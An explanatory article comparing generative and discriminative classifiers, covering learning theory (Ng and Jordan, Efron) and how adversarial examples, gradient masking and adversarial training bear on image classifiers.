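# Generative and discriminative classifiers, and whether the difference predicts vulnerability to adversarial examples

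## What do the two kinds of classifier learn, and what is an adversarial example?

A classifier is a procedure that takes an input, such as an e-mail or a photograph, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and textbooks divide them into two kinds according to what they learn. A discriminative classifier learns to predict the label directly from the input. A generative classifier learns what the inputs of each class look like, then works out which class a new input most probably came from. For example, a discriminative spam filter learns how much each word should count for or against the label "spam". A generative filter estimates how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail, and labels a new e-mail by comparing the two.

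For a long time, the choice between generative and discriminative classifiers was mainly a matter of accuracy and of how much data one had. It began to matter for another reason when researchers found that accurate classifiers are easy to fool on purpose. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that a change too small for a person to see can, with high probability, make a state-of-the-art neural network mislabel an image. Most such networks are discriminative, so they may be fragile because they learn only where one class ends and the next begins, without learning a description of the classes themselves. Testing this hypothesis requires exact definitions of the two kinds of classifier and of what counts as fooling one.

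### From the input to the label, and the other way round

A classifier needs the posterior, p(y|x), which is the probability of label y given input x. *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (Bishop, 2006) proves that picking the label with the highest true posterior gives the fewest possible errors. This rule is called the Bayes-optimal classifier. In practice, nobody knows the true posterior, and the two kinds of classifier approximate it in different ways.

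A discriminative classifier models p(y|x) directly. The simplest example is logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the input's features and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to make the training labels as probable as possible given their inputs. An ordinary neural network for images does the same with a far more complicated function in place of the weighted sum. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, also call a method discriminative if it learns a direct map from inputs to labels without computing a probability. Bishop puts those methods in a separate category, but the distinction matters little for robustness, because an attacker only has to change the predicted label.

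A generative classifier models two other things: the class-conditional distribution p(x|y), which describes how inputs vary within class y, and the prior p(y), which is usually just the share of training examples with that label. Bayes' rule then turns them into a posterior:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), where p(x) is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all labels y.

The denominator is the same for every label, so a classifier can ignore it and choose the label with the largest p(x|y) p(y), as described in MIT's course notes *Discriminative vs Generative Classification*.

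Modelling p(x|y) is the much harder task. According to the MIT notes, a full description of one class needs about 2^d probabilities when the inputs have d yes-or-no features, which is impractical unless d is tiny. The classic solution, naive Bayes, treats the features as independent within each class and so needs only d probabilities per class. In the chapter *Linear Discriminant Analysis* of his textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning* (2024), Murphy fits such a model to MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, after reducing each pixel to black or white. The whole model is a table of the probability that each pixel is on for each digit. It labels 84.3% of test images correctly, even though neighbouring pixels in a pen stroke are not independent.

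A generative and a discriminative classifier can have the same formula and differ only in how they are fitted. For example, a generative classifier that fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same spread to each class, then applies Bayes' rule, has a posterior of exactly the same form as logistic regression. The generative method chooses parameters that make the inputs and labels jointly probable, whereas logistic regression chooses weights that make the labels probable given the inputs, and Murphy notes that the answers generally differ. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Bishop and Lasserre (2007) go further, arguing that the common practice of training a generative model only to predict labels turns it into a different model. In their view, the parameters that predict the label are then separate from any that describe the inputs, so the class densities need not resemble the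 data, and the classifier may not have learned what its classes look like.

A generative classifier derives its boundary from its densities, so errors in the densities can also damage the boundary. In an artificial example from Bishop and Lasserre, two classes form horizontally stretched clouds, but the model can use only round ones. With 200 training points per class, two of them labelled, the purely generative fit produced a boundary at right angles to the correct one.

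### Why the boundary depends only on a ratio

With two classes, 1 and 0, dividing one posterior by the other gives

p(1|x) / p(0|x) = [p(x|1) / p(x|0)] × [p(1) / p(0)].

The term p(x) has cancelled. The decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the preferred label changes, lies where this product equals one, so its position depends only on the ratio of the class densities and on the priors. Multiplying both densities by the same positive function of x, chosen so that each still integrates to one, changes no decision. Many different density models therefore share a single boundary, and one cannot recover the densities from it. Bishop draws a case in which one class's density has two humps, one of which has no effect on the posterior.

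The statistician Vladimir Vapnik advised against modelling densities when only labels are needed, because doing so means solving a more general problem first. Ng and Jordan quote this advice and dispute it, because they found that generative classifiers can be more accurate when training examples are few. The extra information a generative classifier learns can also protect against an attacker, but only if the classifier uses it, and a one-dimensional example shows how easily it goes unused.

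Suppose the input is a single number. Class +1 follows a normal distribution with mean +1 and standard deviation 1; class −1 has mean −1 and the same spread; both are equally common. The logarithm of the ratio above, the log-odds, is then

[(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / 2 = 2x.

The boundary is at 0, and the posterior for class +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). A second pair of classes, with means +4 and −4 and standard deviation 2, also has log-odds of 2x, so its posteriors are the same at every x even though its inputs are distributed quite differently.

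| Input x | Density under class +1 (means ±1, s.d. 1) | Density under class +1 (means ±4, s.d. 2) | Posterior for class +1, in both worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.065 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.0044 | 0.20 | 0.9997 |
| 10 | about 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0022 | 0.999999998 |

In the first world, an input of 10 lies nine standard deviations from the mean of class +1 and should essentially never occur. In the second, it lies three standard deviations out and is only a little unusual. Bayes' rule gives class +1 a probability within about two billionths of 1 in both worlds, because p(x) divides out and the density under class −1 is roughly 500 million times smaller than under class +1. The generative classifier therefore contains information about how unusual the input is, but the step that produces the label discards it.

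The remedy is to let the classifier refuse to answer. Bishop describes a reject option, under which the system declines whenever the largest posterior falls below a threshold, and this catches ambiguous inputs. With a threshold of 0.95, the classifier in the first world would decline inputs between about −1.47 and +1.47, but it would still classify an input of 10. Catching strange inputs requires a threshold on p(x) itself, which is called outlier or novelty detection. If the classifier declines every input with p(x) below 0.0001, it rejects anything beyond about ±4.9, including roughly one genuine input in 20,000. An ordinary discriminative classifier can apply the threshold on the posterior but not the one on p(x), because it doesn't model p(x). This gives the generative kind an advantage, but only where refusing is allowed. A classifier that must always name a class uses only the ratio,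 and far from the data that ratio depends on how the fitted densities tail off.

### Generative classifiers and "generative AI"

A model of p(x|y) is called "generative" because one can sample new inputs of class y from it. The phrase "generative AI" refers to systems that produce text, images or sound, and whether such a system acts as a generative classifier depends on how one uses it. If one asks a language model whether an e-mail is spam, it computes the probability that the word "spam" follows a text containing the e-mail. This is p(label | input), so the model is acting as a discriminative classifier, even though it can also generate e-mails. To use the same model as a generative classifier, one would put the label first, compute the probability of the e-mail's full text after "spam" and after "not spam", multiply each by the prior probability of its label, and compare the results.

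### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, even though the true class is unchanged. In experiments, "slightly" means within a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make. The size of the change can be measured by the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, or by the L2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel).

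These two measures allow very different changes to an image. An MNIST digit has 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, with brightness scaled to run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change all 784 pixels by a tenth of that range, which looks like faint noise. The L2 length of this change is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. An attacker with an L2 budget of 2.8 could instead turn seven pixels from black to white and leave the other 777 unchanged, which the L-infinity budget forbids. Resistance under one norm may not carry over to the other, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and ε.

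For a linear classifier, one can calculate exactly how much change it takes to cross the boundary. If the label depends on the sign of the score w·x + b, Bishop and Bishop (2024) show in *Deep Learning* that the L2 distance from an input to the boundary is the absolute score divided by the length of w. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker lowers the score most by moving every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight. These small changes all push the score in the same direction, so they add up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 784 weights of equal size and ε = 0.1, the total shift is about as large as 78 pixels could produce by changing across their full range.

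Both norms are stand-ins for the requirement that a person would still give the image the same label, and keeping ε small is a crude way to meet it. Mądry and colleagues focus on L-infinity but name more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity as an important direction for future work.

### How attacks work

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can compute its gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier gets worse at giving the true label. In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the target, so they build adversarial examples against a substitute model and hope that these also fool the target. A decision-based attack uses only the labels that the target returns. It typically starts from an input that the target already misclassifies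 and moves it step by step towards the original image, while keeping it misclassified.

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent. Despite the name, the attacker climbs the loss:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
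4. Wherever a pixel has drifted further than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit.
5. Repeat the last three steps, often from several random starting points.

With ε = 0.1, a pixel of brightness 0.50 can end up between 0.40 and 0.60. Step 4 is the L-infinity version; under an L2 limit, the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation back to the permitted length. The same procedure can be used against a generative classifier, where the attacker increases the density of the input under a wrong class relative to its density under the right one. If the classifier also rejects inputs with a low p(x), the attacker adds a term that keeps p(x) above the threshold.

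Researchers report clean accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly with no attack, alongside robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly under the strongest attack they tried within the budget. Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy under the best possible attack within that budget. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack then makes it mislabel 400 of those. Its measured robust accuracy is 50%, but the attack may have missed adversarial examples for some of the remaining 500 images. A better attack could lower the figure, and only a mathematical proof covering every permitted change can show that none would.

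Accuracy can be much higher against transfer attacks than against white-box attacks. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept an accuracy above 64% against transfer attacks and 46% against their strongest white-box attacks. They also tested whether projected gradient descent misses much stronger adversarial examples. They restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images, and the final loss values clustered tightly. They therefore conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do significantly better, but concede that isolated points with higher loss may exist.

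### Gradient masking

That conjecture assumes that following a model's gradients leads an attack to adversarial examples. In gradient masking, a model appears robust because its gradients don't guide the attack to the adversarial examples that still exist. Multiplying the one-dimensional classifier's log-odds by 100 illustrates this. The posterior for class +1 becomes 1/(1 + e^(−200x)), while the boundary stays at 0 and every decision stays the same. But at x = 1 the slope of the loss is now around 10⁻⁸⁵, which a computer working at ordinary precision stores as zero, so projected gradient descent does not move. An attacker who ignores gradients and tries smaller values of x crosses the boundary at once.

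Generative classifiers in particular may mask their gradients unintentionally, because their probabilities can be too extreme. Murphy warns that naive Bayes often gives probabilities very close to 0 or 1, since it treats correlated features as independent evidence.

Athalye and colleagues (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways that gradients can become obfuscated. They can be missing or wrong because some step in the model is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. They can be random because the defence uses randomness at test time. Or they can vanish or explode in a very deep computation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) traces vanishing and exploding gradients to defences that run a network repeatedly on its own output, which is like running one extremely deep network. Generative classifiers built on large neural models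 can have these problems too, since many of them estimate p(x|y) by random sampling or by long chains of network evaluations. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference that claimed white-box security without a proof, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

They got around each cause with an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. If a step has no gradient, the attacker computes one from a smooth approximation of that step. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Serban (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, attributes much of the false security in this field to defences that assume the attacker does not know about them. Resisting only standard attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, and *Measuring the False Sense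 of Security* (2022) adds that building a strong enough attack is slow and often far from obvious.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists several easily checked patterns that a sound evaluation should show. Attacks that use gradients should outperform attacks that don't, and allowing more iterations or larger changes to the input should raise the success rate. An attack that can change the input without limit should succeed every time, and if it doesn't, the attack is broken.

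### Adversarial training

The main discriminative defence does without any model of p(x|y). Adversarial training trains a classifier on perturbed inputs that come from attacking it during training. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a single formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the classifier's parameters, L the loss, δ the perturbation, S the set of perturbations within the budget, and E the average over inputs and their true labels. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that keep the average loss as low as possible under those perturbations. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of training images, the trainer runs projected gradient descent against the current network to perturb the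 images, then updates the network on the perturbed images with their original labels. A ten-step attack adds ten gradient computations to every update.

If training could bring the inner maximum close to zero for every input, no permitted perturbation would fool the classifier. Real training falls well short of that, as the 46% on CIFAR-10 shows. The formula also covers only the perturbations in S, so it does not guarantee robustness to a larger ε or another norm. Projected gradient descent only approximates the inner maximum, which cannot be computed exactly, so a network that learned to mask its gradients would appear robust during training.

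## Which kind is more accurate, and how does that depend on the amount of data?

Which kind of classifier is more accurate depends on how well the generative classifier's assumptions fit the data and on how many training examples there are. Researchers compared the two kinds on ordinary accuracy long before they considered adversarial attacks.

### When the generative model is true

Efron (1975) compared logistic regression with normal discriminant analysis, the generative classifier that fits a Gaussian with the same spread to each class. He assumed the inputs come from two such Gaussians. Both methods then have the right formula for the posterior, and with unlimited data both would reach the Bayes-optimal classifier. With limited data, normal discriminant analysis gets closer to it.

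Efron measured the gap by asymptotic relative efficiency, which is built on a classifier's excess error: its error rate minus that of the Bayes-optimal classifier. In this setting, the excess error of both methods shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. Lee (2010), in *Comparison of the Efficiency of Classification Methods*, defines the efficiency of logistic regression as the limit, as m grows, of

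(excess error of normal discriminant analysis) / (excess error of logistic regression).

Efron found that logistic regression is typically between one half and two thirds as efficient as normal discriminant analysis. An efficiency of one half means that logistic regression needs about twice as many examples to get equally close to the best possible error.

The figure depends heavily on how far apart the classes are. In Lee's table for two equally common classes, separation is the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation within a class. The table's other two discriminative methods are the linear support vector machine, which penalises training points that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and a linear classifier that minimises the exponential loss used in boosting.

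| Separation | Lowest possible error | Efficiency of logistic regression | Efficiency of support vector machine | Efficiency with exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15.9% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 2.5 | 10.6% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| 3.0 | 6.7% | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 3.5 | 4.0% | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 4.0 | 2.3% | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

Efron's "one half to two thirds" corresponds to separations of roughly 3 to 3.5. The three discriminative methods also differ a good deal from one another, so the loss function matters as well as the kind of classifier.

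Logistic regression becomes less efficient than normal discriminant analysis as the classes move apart, because it learns only from the labels and takes the inputs as given. A training point far from the boundary has a predictable label, so it adds almost nothing to the fit. Its contribution is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the posterior. For a point at the centre of its class, that product is 0.105 when the classes are 2 standard deviations apart and about 0.0003 when they are 4 apart. Normal discriminant analysis uses every point equally to locate the class means. The two one-dimensional worlds described earlier, with means ±1 and ±4, have these separations of 2 and 4. Their posteriors are the same function of x, yet logistic regression needs about 1.1 times as many examples as normal discriminant analysis in the first world and 2.9 times as many in the second.

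A low efficiency need not mean many more mistakes, because it is a ratio of two small quantities. McLachlan and Byth (1979) derived the expected error rates of logistic regression in the same Gaussian setting and compared them with those of normal discriminant analysis. With ten features, 1,000 training examples and a separation of 3, the best possible error is 6.68%. By the large-sample formula that Lee gives, normal discriminant analysis would reach about 6.82% and logistic regression about 6.90%, a difference of less than one mistake per thousand inputs.

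### Vapnik's advice and the consensus against generative classifiers

If the inputs are not Gaussian, normal discriminant analysis may converge to the wrong boundary, and more data will not correct it. Vapnik warned against this kind of failure when he advised "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". A classifier that fits each class's entire density can lose accuracy at the boundary by fitting regions that are irrelevant to the label.

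Ng and Jordan report that by 2001 the consensus was that discriminative classifiers were almost always preferable, apart from questions of computation and missing data. They also report the folk wisdom that the number of examples needed to fit a model grows roughly in proportion to its number of free parameters. If that were right, two classifiers with similar numbers of parameters should need similar amounts of data, and the generative one would have little advantage. Ng and Jordan tested both beliefs.

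### A generative-discriminative pair

Ng and Jordan isolated the effect of the fitting method by comparing pairs of classifiers that share a formula and differ only in how they are fitted. They call these generative-discriminative pairs, and their main one is naive Bayes and logistic regression. The discriminative classifier in a pair may be fitted to maximise the probability of the labels, as logistic regression normally is, or to minimise the number of training errors.

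Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class, so its log-odds are a sum with one term per feature:

log [p(1|x) / p(0|x)] = log [p(1) / p(0)] + Σ log [p(xᵢ|1) / p(xᵢ|0)].

Suppose a word appears in 20% of spam and 2% of ordinary mail. Its presence adds ln(0.20/0.02) = 2.3 to the log-odds of spam, and its absence adds ln(0.80/0.98) = −0.2. A yes-or-no feature has only two values, so each term is a weight times the feature plus a constant, and the sum has the form w·x + b, exactly as in logistic regression. For continuous features, Ng and Jordan get the same result by giving each feature a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in both classes.

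UW-Madison's lecture slides *Discriminative vs. Generative Learning* give redundant features as a case where the two methods choose different weights. If two words always appear together, the second adds no information, but naive Bayes counts both and adds 4.6 to the log-odds of spam when it should add 2.3. If the rest of the e-mail contributes −3, the correct total is −0.7 and the e-mail is probably not spam, but naive Bayes gets +1.6 and labels it spam. Logistic regression can avoid this error by giving each word half the weight.

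### With unlimited data, the discriminative member wins or ties

Ng and Jordan prove in Proposition 1 that, with unlimited data, the discriminative classifier's error is never higher than the generative classifier's. This is because the discriminative classifier converges to the best linear classifier, and naive Bayes, the generative one, is also linear and so cannot beat it. If the features are independent within each class, the two converge to the same classifier, according to the UW-Madison slides.

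The proposition does not tell anyone how much data is enough. For the discriminative member, Ng and Jordan apply a standard result of Vapnik's. With n features and m training examples, its error exceeds that of the best linear classifier by at most something of order

√[(n/m) log(m/n)].

Because only the ratio of examples to features, m/n, appears here, keeping the excess below a fixed level takes a number of examples proportional to n. This is because a linear classifier with n free weights can usually fit any labels on about n points, even random ones. A perfect score on the training set is therefore no evidence that the classifier has learned anything until m is well above n.

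### Why naive Bayes can need far fewer examples

Naive Bayes estimates each of its parameters separately, by counting. To estimate how often a word appears in spam, it uses every spam e-mail in the training set, however many other words it tracks. Extra features reduce accuracy only because more estimates mean more chances that one of them is far wrong.

Lemma 3 in Ng and Jordan's paper shows that this risk grows slowly. The chance that a single observed frequency differs from the true one by more than t falls exponentially with the number of examples, m. With 2n frequencies to estimate, the chance that at least one is off by more than t is at most 2n times as large, and a modest number of further examples offsets that increase. With probability 1 − q, all the parameters are within t of their limiting values once m is of order (1/t²) log(n/q).

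For t = 0.05 and q = 0.05, the bound underlying the lemma requires about 200 × ln(80n) examples of each class. The table compares this with a requirement that starts at the same level but grows in proportion to the number of features.

| Features | Examples per class, logarithmic growth | Examples per class, linear growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 1,000 | 2,260 | 18,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,720 | 180,000 |
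| 100,000 | 3,180 | 1,800,000 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of features adds about 460 examples under logarithmic growth and multiplies the number needed by ten under linear growth. The absolute numbers are pessimistic because the bound has to hold for any frequencies, but Ng and Jordan's argument relies on the difference in growth rates.

Accurate parameters do not guarantee accurate labels. The log-odds add up n terms, and n small errors can add up to a large one. Theorem 4 deals with this by asking how many inputs have log-odds so close to zero that the accumulated error could change their label. Let G(τ) be the probability that naive Bayes, with its limiting parameters, labels an input correctly but with log-odds within τn of zero. The theorem then bounds the error after m examples:

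error of naive Bayes ≤ its limiting error + G(τ), with τ of order √(log n / m).

If G(τ) becomes small as τ does, whatever the number of features, order log n examples are therefore enough. Ng and Jordan give conditions under which this happens. If at least a fixed fraction of the features carry information about the class, the average log-odds grow in proportion to n, which moves them out of the danger zone around zero. The log-odds also must not vary too much between inputs. If the features are independent within each class, G(τ) shrinks exponentially with n. If they are strongly correlated, the guarantee can fail. For example, if every feature is a copy of the same one, adding copies stretches the log-odds and the danger zone equally, so the share of inputs inside it stays the same.

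The fraction of informative features matters just as much. Suppose a spam filter tracks 10,000 words, of which only ten differ in frequency between spam and ordinary mail. Only those ten words add useful information to the log-odds, but all 10,000 add sampling error. Lemma 3 still holds for this filter, but the bound in Theorem 4 no longer gives a useful guarantee.

The log n figure for naive Bayes holds on data that satisfy these conditions, while the order n figure for logistic regression is a worst case over all possible data. Ng and Jordan do not prove that logistic regression needs order n examples under the same conditions, so the theory makes an advantage for naive Bayes plausible but does not establish it.

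### The 15 datasets

If the theory describes real data, naive Bayes should be more accurate with few examples, and logistic regression should catch up and usually overtake it as examples accumulate. Ng and Jordan call these the two regimes. They tested the prediction on 15 small datasets, eight with continuous features and seven with discrete ones, from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection for comparing methods. The tasks included predicting whether a house in Boston cost more than the median, telling handwritten 2s from 3s, and predicting party from voting records. For each training-set size, they averaged the error over 1,000 random divisions into training and test data.

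Ng and Jordan concluded that the results matched the theory "surprisingly well", with a few exceptions in which logistic regression never caught up with naive Bayes. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, count six exceptions: two of the eight continuous datasets and four of the seven discrete ones. Logistic regression came out ahead on the other nine. Ng and Jordan attribute the exceptions mainly to datasets too small for logistic regression to catch up. This may well be right, since one of these datasets, on prescribing contact lenses, has only 24 examples, but it also means that those datasets cannot confirm the prediction.

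Ng and Jordan's setup probably exaggerated the weakness of logistic regression on small training sets. When a linear boundary can separate the training examples perfectly, infinitely many boundaries can, and Ng and Jordan chose among them at random. In practice, people usually add regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights or a preference for boundaries far from the training points. Ng and Jordan acknowledge that this often improves logistic regression, but they leave it out because, they argue, it changes the family of models. They did give naive Bayes a mild safeguard by adding one imaginary example to each count so that no probability would be zero.

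The proofs also assume that the discriminative classifier directly minimises its number of training errors, known as 0-1 error. That is computationally impractical, so logistic regression maximises the probability of the labels instead. If its formula for the posterior is wrong, the weights that make the labels most probable may not be the ones that make the fewest mistakes. The proofs then don't guarantee that logistic regression will match or beat naive Bayes given enough data.

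### Doubts about the two regimes

Efron found only a modest gain from modelling the inputs, whereas Ng and Jordan found a potentially enormous one. Ng and Jordan attribute much of the difference to the covariance matrix, which records how features vary together. Efron's Gaussians have a full matrix, with 5,050 separate entries for 100 features. Ng and Jordan's naive version assumes that features do not vary together, so it estimates only 100 variances. A full matrix cannot be inverted if there are fewer examples than features, so normal discriminant analysis with a full matrix cannot learn much faster than logistic regression. The faster learning that Ng and Jordan found therefore comes from the independence assumption, and a generative classifier without that assumption does not have the same advantage.

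Xue and Titterington make this objection in more detail. They repeated the experiments on the same 15 datasets and added normal discriminant analysis with a full covariance matrix. They saw the two regimes in all eight continuous datasets and three of the seven discrete ones under the independence assumption, and in six of the eight continuous datasets with a full covariance matrix. The full-covariance version generally beat logistic regression on small training sets and roughly matched it on large ones, so there was weaker evidence that the discriminative classifier eventually becomes more accurate.

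They also simulated 16 two-feature datasets, with inputs drawn from four families of distribution. When the inputs were Gaussian with the same spread in both classes, the matching version of discriminant analysis did best at every training-set size they tried. When the inputs were log-normal, a lopsided distribution with a long tail, logistic regression generally did better, and they found no convincing evidence that the generative classifiers learned faster. The crossover happens only when the generative model is close enough to the truth to do better on small training sets but wrong enough to do worse on large ones.

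These simulations show that the two regimes do not always occur, but they do not test Ng and Jordan's central claim, which is about what happens as the number of features, n, grows. The simulations use only two features, and log n and n differ little when n is that small.

The crossover may come from how rigid a model is, whether or not it is generative. Xue and Titterington tested whether individual features in the continuous datasets followed a Gaussian distribution within each class, and the tests mostly rejected it. In the Boston housing data, they rejected it for all 13 features. The generative classifiers still did well on small training sets. Xue and Titterington suggest that the wrong assumptions may themselves be why these classifiers learn quickly, because a rigid model has less to estimate and so varies less from one training set to the next. They also cite Perlich, Provost and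 Simonoff (2003), who found that logistic regression was better than decision trees on small training sets and worse on large ones. Neither method models the distribution of the inputs, so the crossover can occur without a generative classifier.

Xue and Titterington conclude that there is no general rule for choosing between the two kinds on real data. The choice depends on whether one has more confidence in a model of p(y|x) or in a model of the inputs and labels together. The UW-Madison slides recommend trying both classifiers to find out which regime a dataset is in.

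### Between the two kinds

Ng and Jordan hoped their analysis would help people design hybrids with the strengths of both generative and discriminative classifiers. Bishop and Lasserre's argument that discriminative training splits a generative model's parameters into two sets suggests a way to build one. One set predicts the label, the other describes the inputs, and a penalty grows with the distance between them. An overwhelming penalty forces the two sets to coincide, which gives the ordinary generative fit. With no penalty, the set that describes the inputs has no effect on the predicted label, and the fit is discriminative. With a penalty in between, what the model learns about the inputs influences the boundary but does not fully determine it, which should help most when the generative model is roughly right and labelled examples are scarce.

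### Pre-trained networks

Ng and Jordan's datasets were small and mostly had few features. Simple linear classifiers have since gained a new use in linear evaluation, where researchers freeze a large neural network already trained on a huge collection of images and train only a linear classifier, by default logistic regression, on the features it produces. In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked whether naive Bayes would do better.

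They first corrected the theory so that it covers any fixed number of classes and applies to logistic regression trained with the loss that people actually minimise. The key step is an inequality showing, roughly, that if a classifier's logistic loss is within r of the best achievable, its error rate is within √(2r) of the best achievable. Under their assumptions, naive Bayes still needs on the order of log n examples, and logistic regression on the order of n.

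The guarantee for logistic regression assumes that the best linear classifier comes close to the best classifier of any kind, and it weakens as the gap between them widens. If the gap in logistic loss is 0.005, the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is within √(2 × 0.005) = 0.1, or ten percentage points, of the limit. Zheng and colleagues cite theoretical work on features from pre-trained networks to argue that such features make the gap small, but they note that this can't be checked directly because the Bayes-optimal classifier is unknown.

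They trained both classifiers on features from seven pre-trained vision networks, using images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They varied the number of training images and averaged over five random draws for each size. Naive Bayes approached its own limiting error faster in all 14 combinations of network and dataset, but it was more accurate than logistic regression on small training sets in only about half of them. They had tuned the regularisation of logistic regression to reproduce published results on the full training sets. If they kept that setting for the small ones, which seems likely from their description, some of the early advantage of naive Bayes may come from poorly tuned logistic regression.

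All three networks trained with labels or captions showed the crossover on both datasets. The four trained on images alone showed it less consistently. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that training with labels produces features that vary more within each class and differ more between classes, both of which speed up naive Bayes in their theory. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this only partly. The two networks with the largest minimum variance within a class were trained on images alone, and one of them showed no crossover on either dataset. One of the networks trained with labels had a smaller minimum difference between classes than three of the four networks trained on images alone.

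The measurements raise a bigger problem with using the theory to explain these results. The proof for naive Bayes needs a bound on the share of inputs whose log-odds lie near zero, as in Ng and Jordan's Theorem 4. The quantities that Zheng and colleagues report for their ResNet-50, a standard image network that produces 2,048 features, give a bound of roughly 1,560 even with unlimited training data. A share cannot exceed 1, so this bound places no limit on it. Zheng and colleagues stress that the particular values do not affect their theorem, which concerns how the need for data grows with the number of features. But the theorem cannot explain why naive Bayes learned quickly on these 2,048 features.

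### Accuracy on unperturbed inputs

These comparisons all measure error on new inputs from the same source as the training data, not on inputs altered to fool the classifier. The theory does not fill this gap. The condition on G(τ) requires most inputs to have log-odds far from zero, but that does not guarantee robustness to attack. An L-infinity attack of size ε can shift a linear classifier's log-odds by ε times the sum of its absolute weights. When a fixed fraction of the features are informative, both that sum and the log-odds grow in proportion to n, the number of features, so adding features does not by itself protect an input. When the independence assumption holds exactly, naive Bayes and logistic regression converge to the same boundary, so the same perturbations fool both.

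## Why might a model of each class be harder to fool than a boundary?

There are three main reasons to expect a generative classifier to resist adversarial examples better than a discriminative one. First, training data can leave a boundary free to run very close to real inputs, and modelling each class might prevent this. Second, adversarial examples might lie where real inputs never occur, in which case a density model should give them a low density. Third, a discriminative classifier can ignore most of its input, whereas a density model has to account for every pixel. Each argument has a premise that fails in some cases.

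### Directions that the training data leave open

Suppose every example of class +1 sits at the point (1, 0) and every example of class −1 at (−1, 0). Linear classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (1, 10) both classify all ordinary test inputs correctly, because the second coordinate is always zero. But the distance from (1, 0) to the boundary is 1 for the first classifier and 1/√101, or about 0.10, for the second. An attacker can fool the second by moving the input just past (0.99, −0.10). This move is almost entirely in the second coordinate, which never varies in real inputs.

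Gradient descent on the logistic loss does not necessarily find the safer boundary. The gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, whose second coordinate is zero, so the second weight stays at its initial value. A generative classifier that assumes equal Gaussian noise in all directions has weights that point from one class mean to the other, in the direction (1, 0), so its second weight is always zero.

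*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) argues that adversarial examples generally arise this way. Real data fill only a thin part of the input space. A boundary that separates the classes there also extends beyond that part, where it can tilt until it lies very close to the data. The paper measures the tilt of a linear classifier by the angle between its weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class with the closer mean. When the classes are equally common, the nearest-centroid classifier is the same as the generative classifier with equal noise in all directions. The weights (1, 10) are at an angle of 84 degrees to the nearest-centroid weights.

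This can happen even if the data are not perfectly flat. Tanay and Griffin work out an example where the data have variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of inputs. If the class means differ only in the high-variance direction, the tilt also reduces the distance from each mean to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

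Tanay and Griffin then trained linear support vector machines to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at seven levels of regularisation. The angle of tilt was about 4 degrees at the strongest level and 83 degrees at the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level, so the extreme tilt did not improve accuracy. It came from overfitting, as the classifier used low-variance directions to classify the last few training images correctly. Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of the same problem, but their experiments cover only linear classifiers.

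### Why gradient descent can miss a robust network

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a simple kind of neural network, training finds a fragile solution even though a robust one exists. The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks, whose hidden units output a weighted sum of the inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The data form k clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster has one of two labels, its centre is √d from the origin, and the directions to different centres are nearly at right angles.

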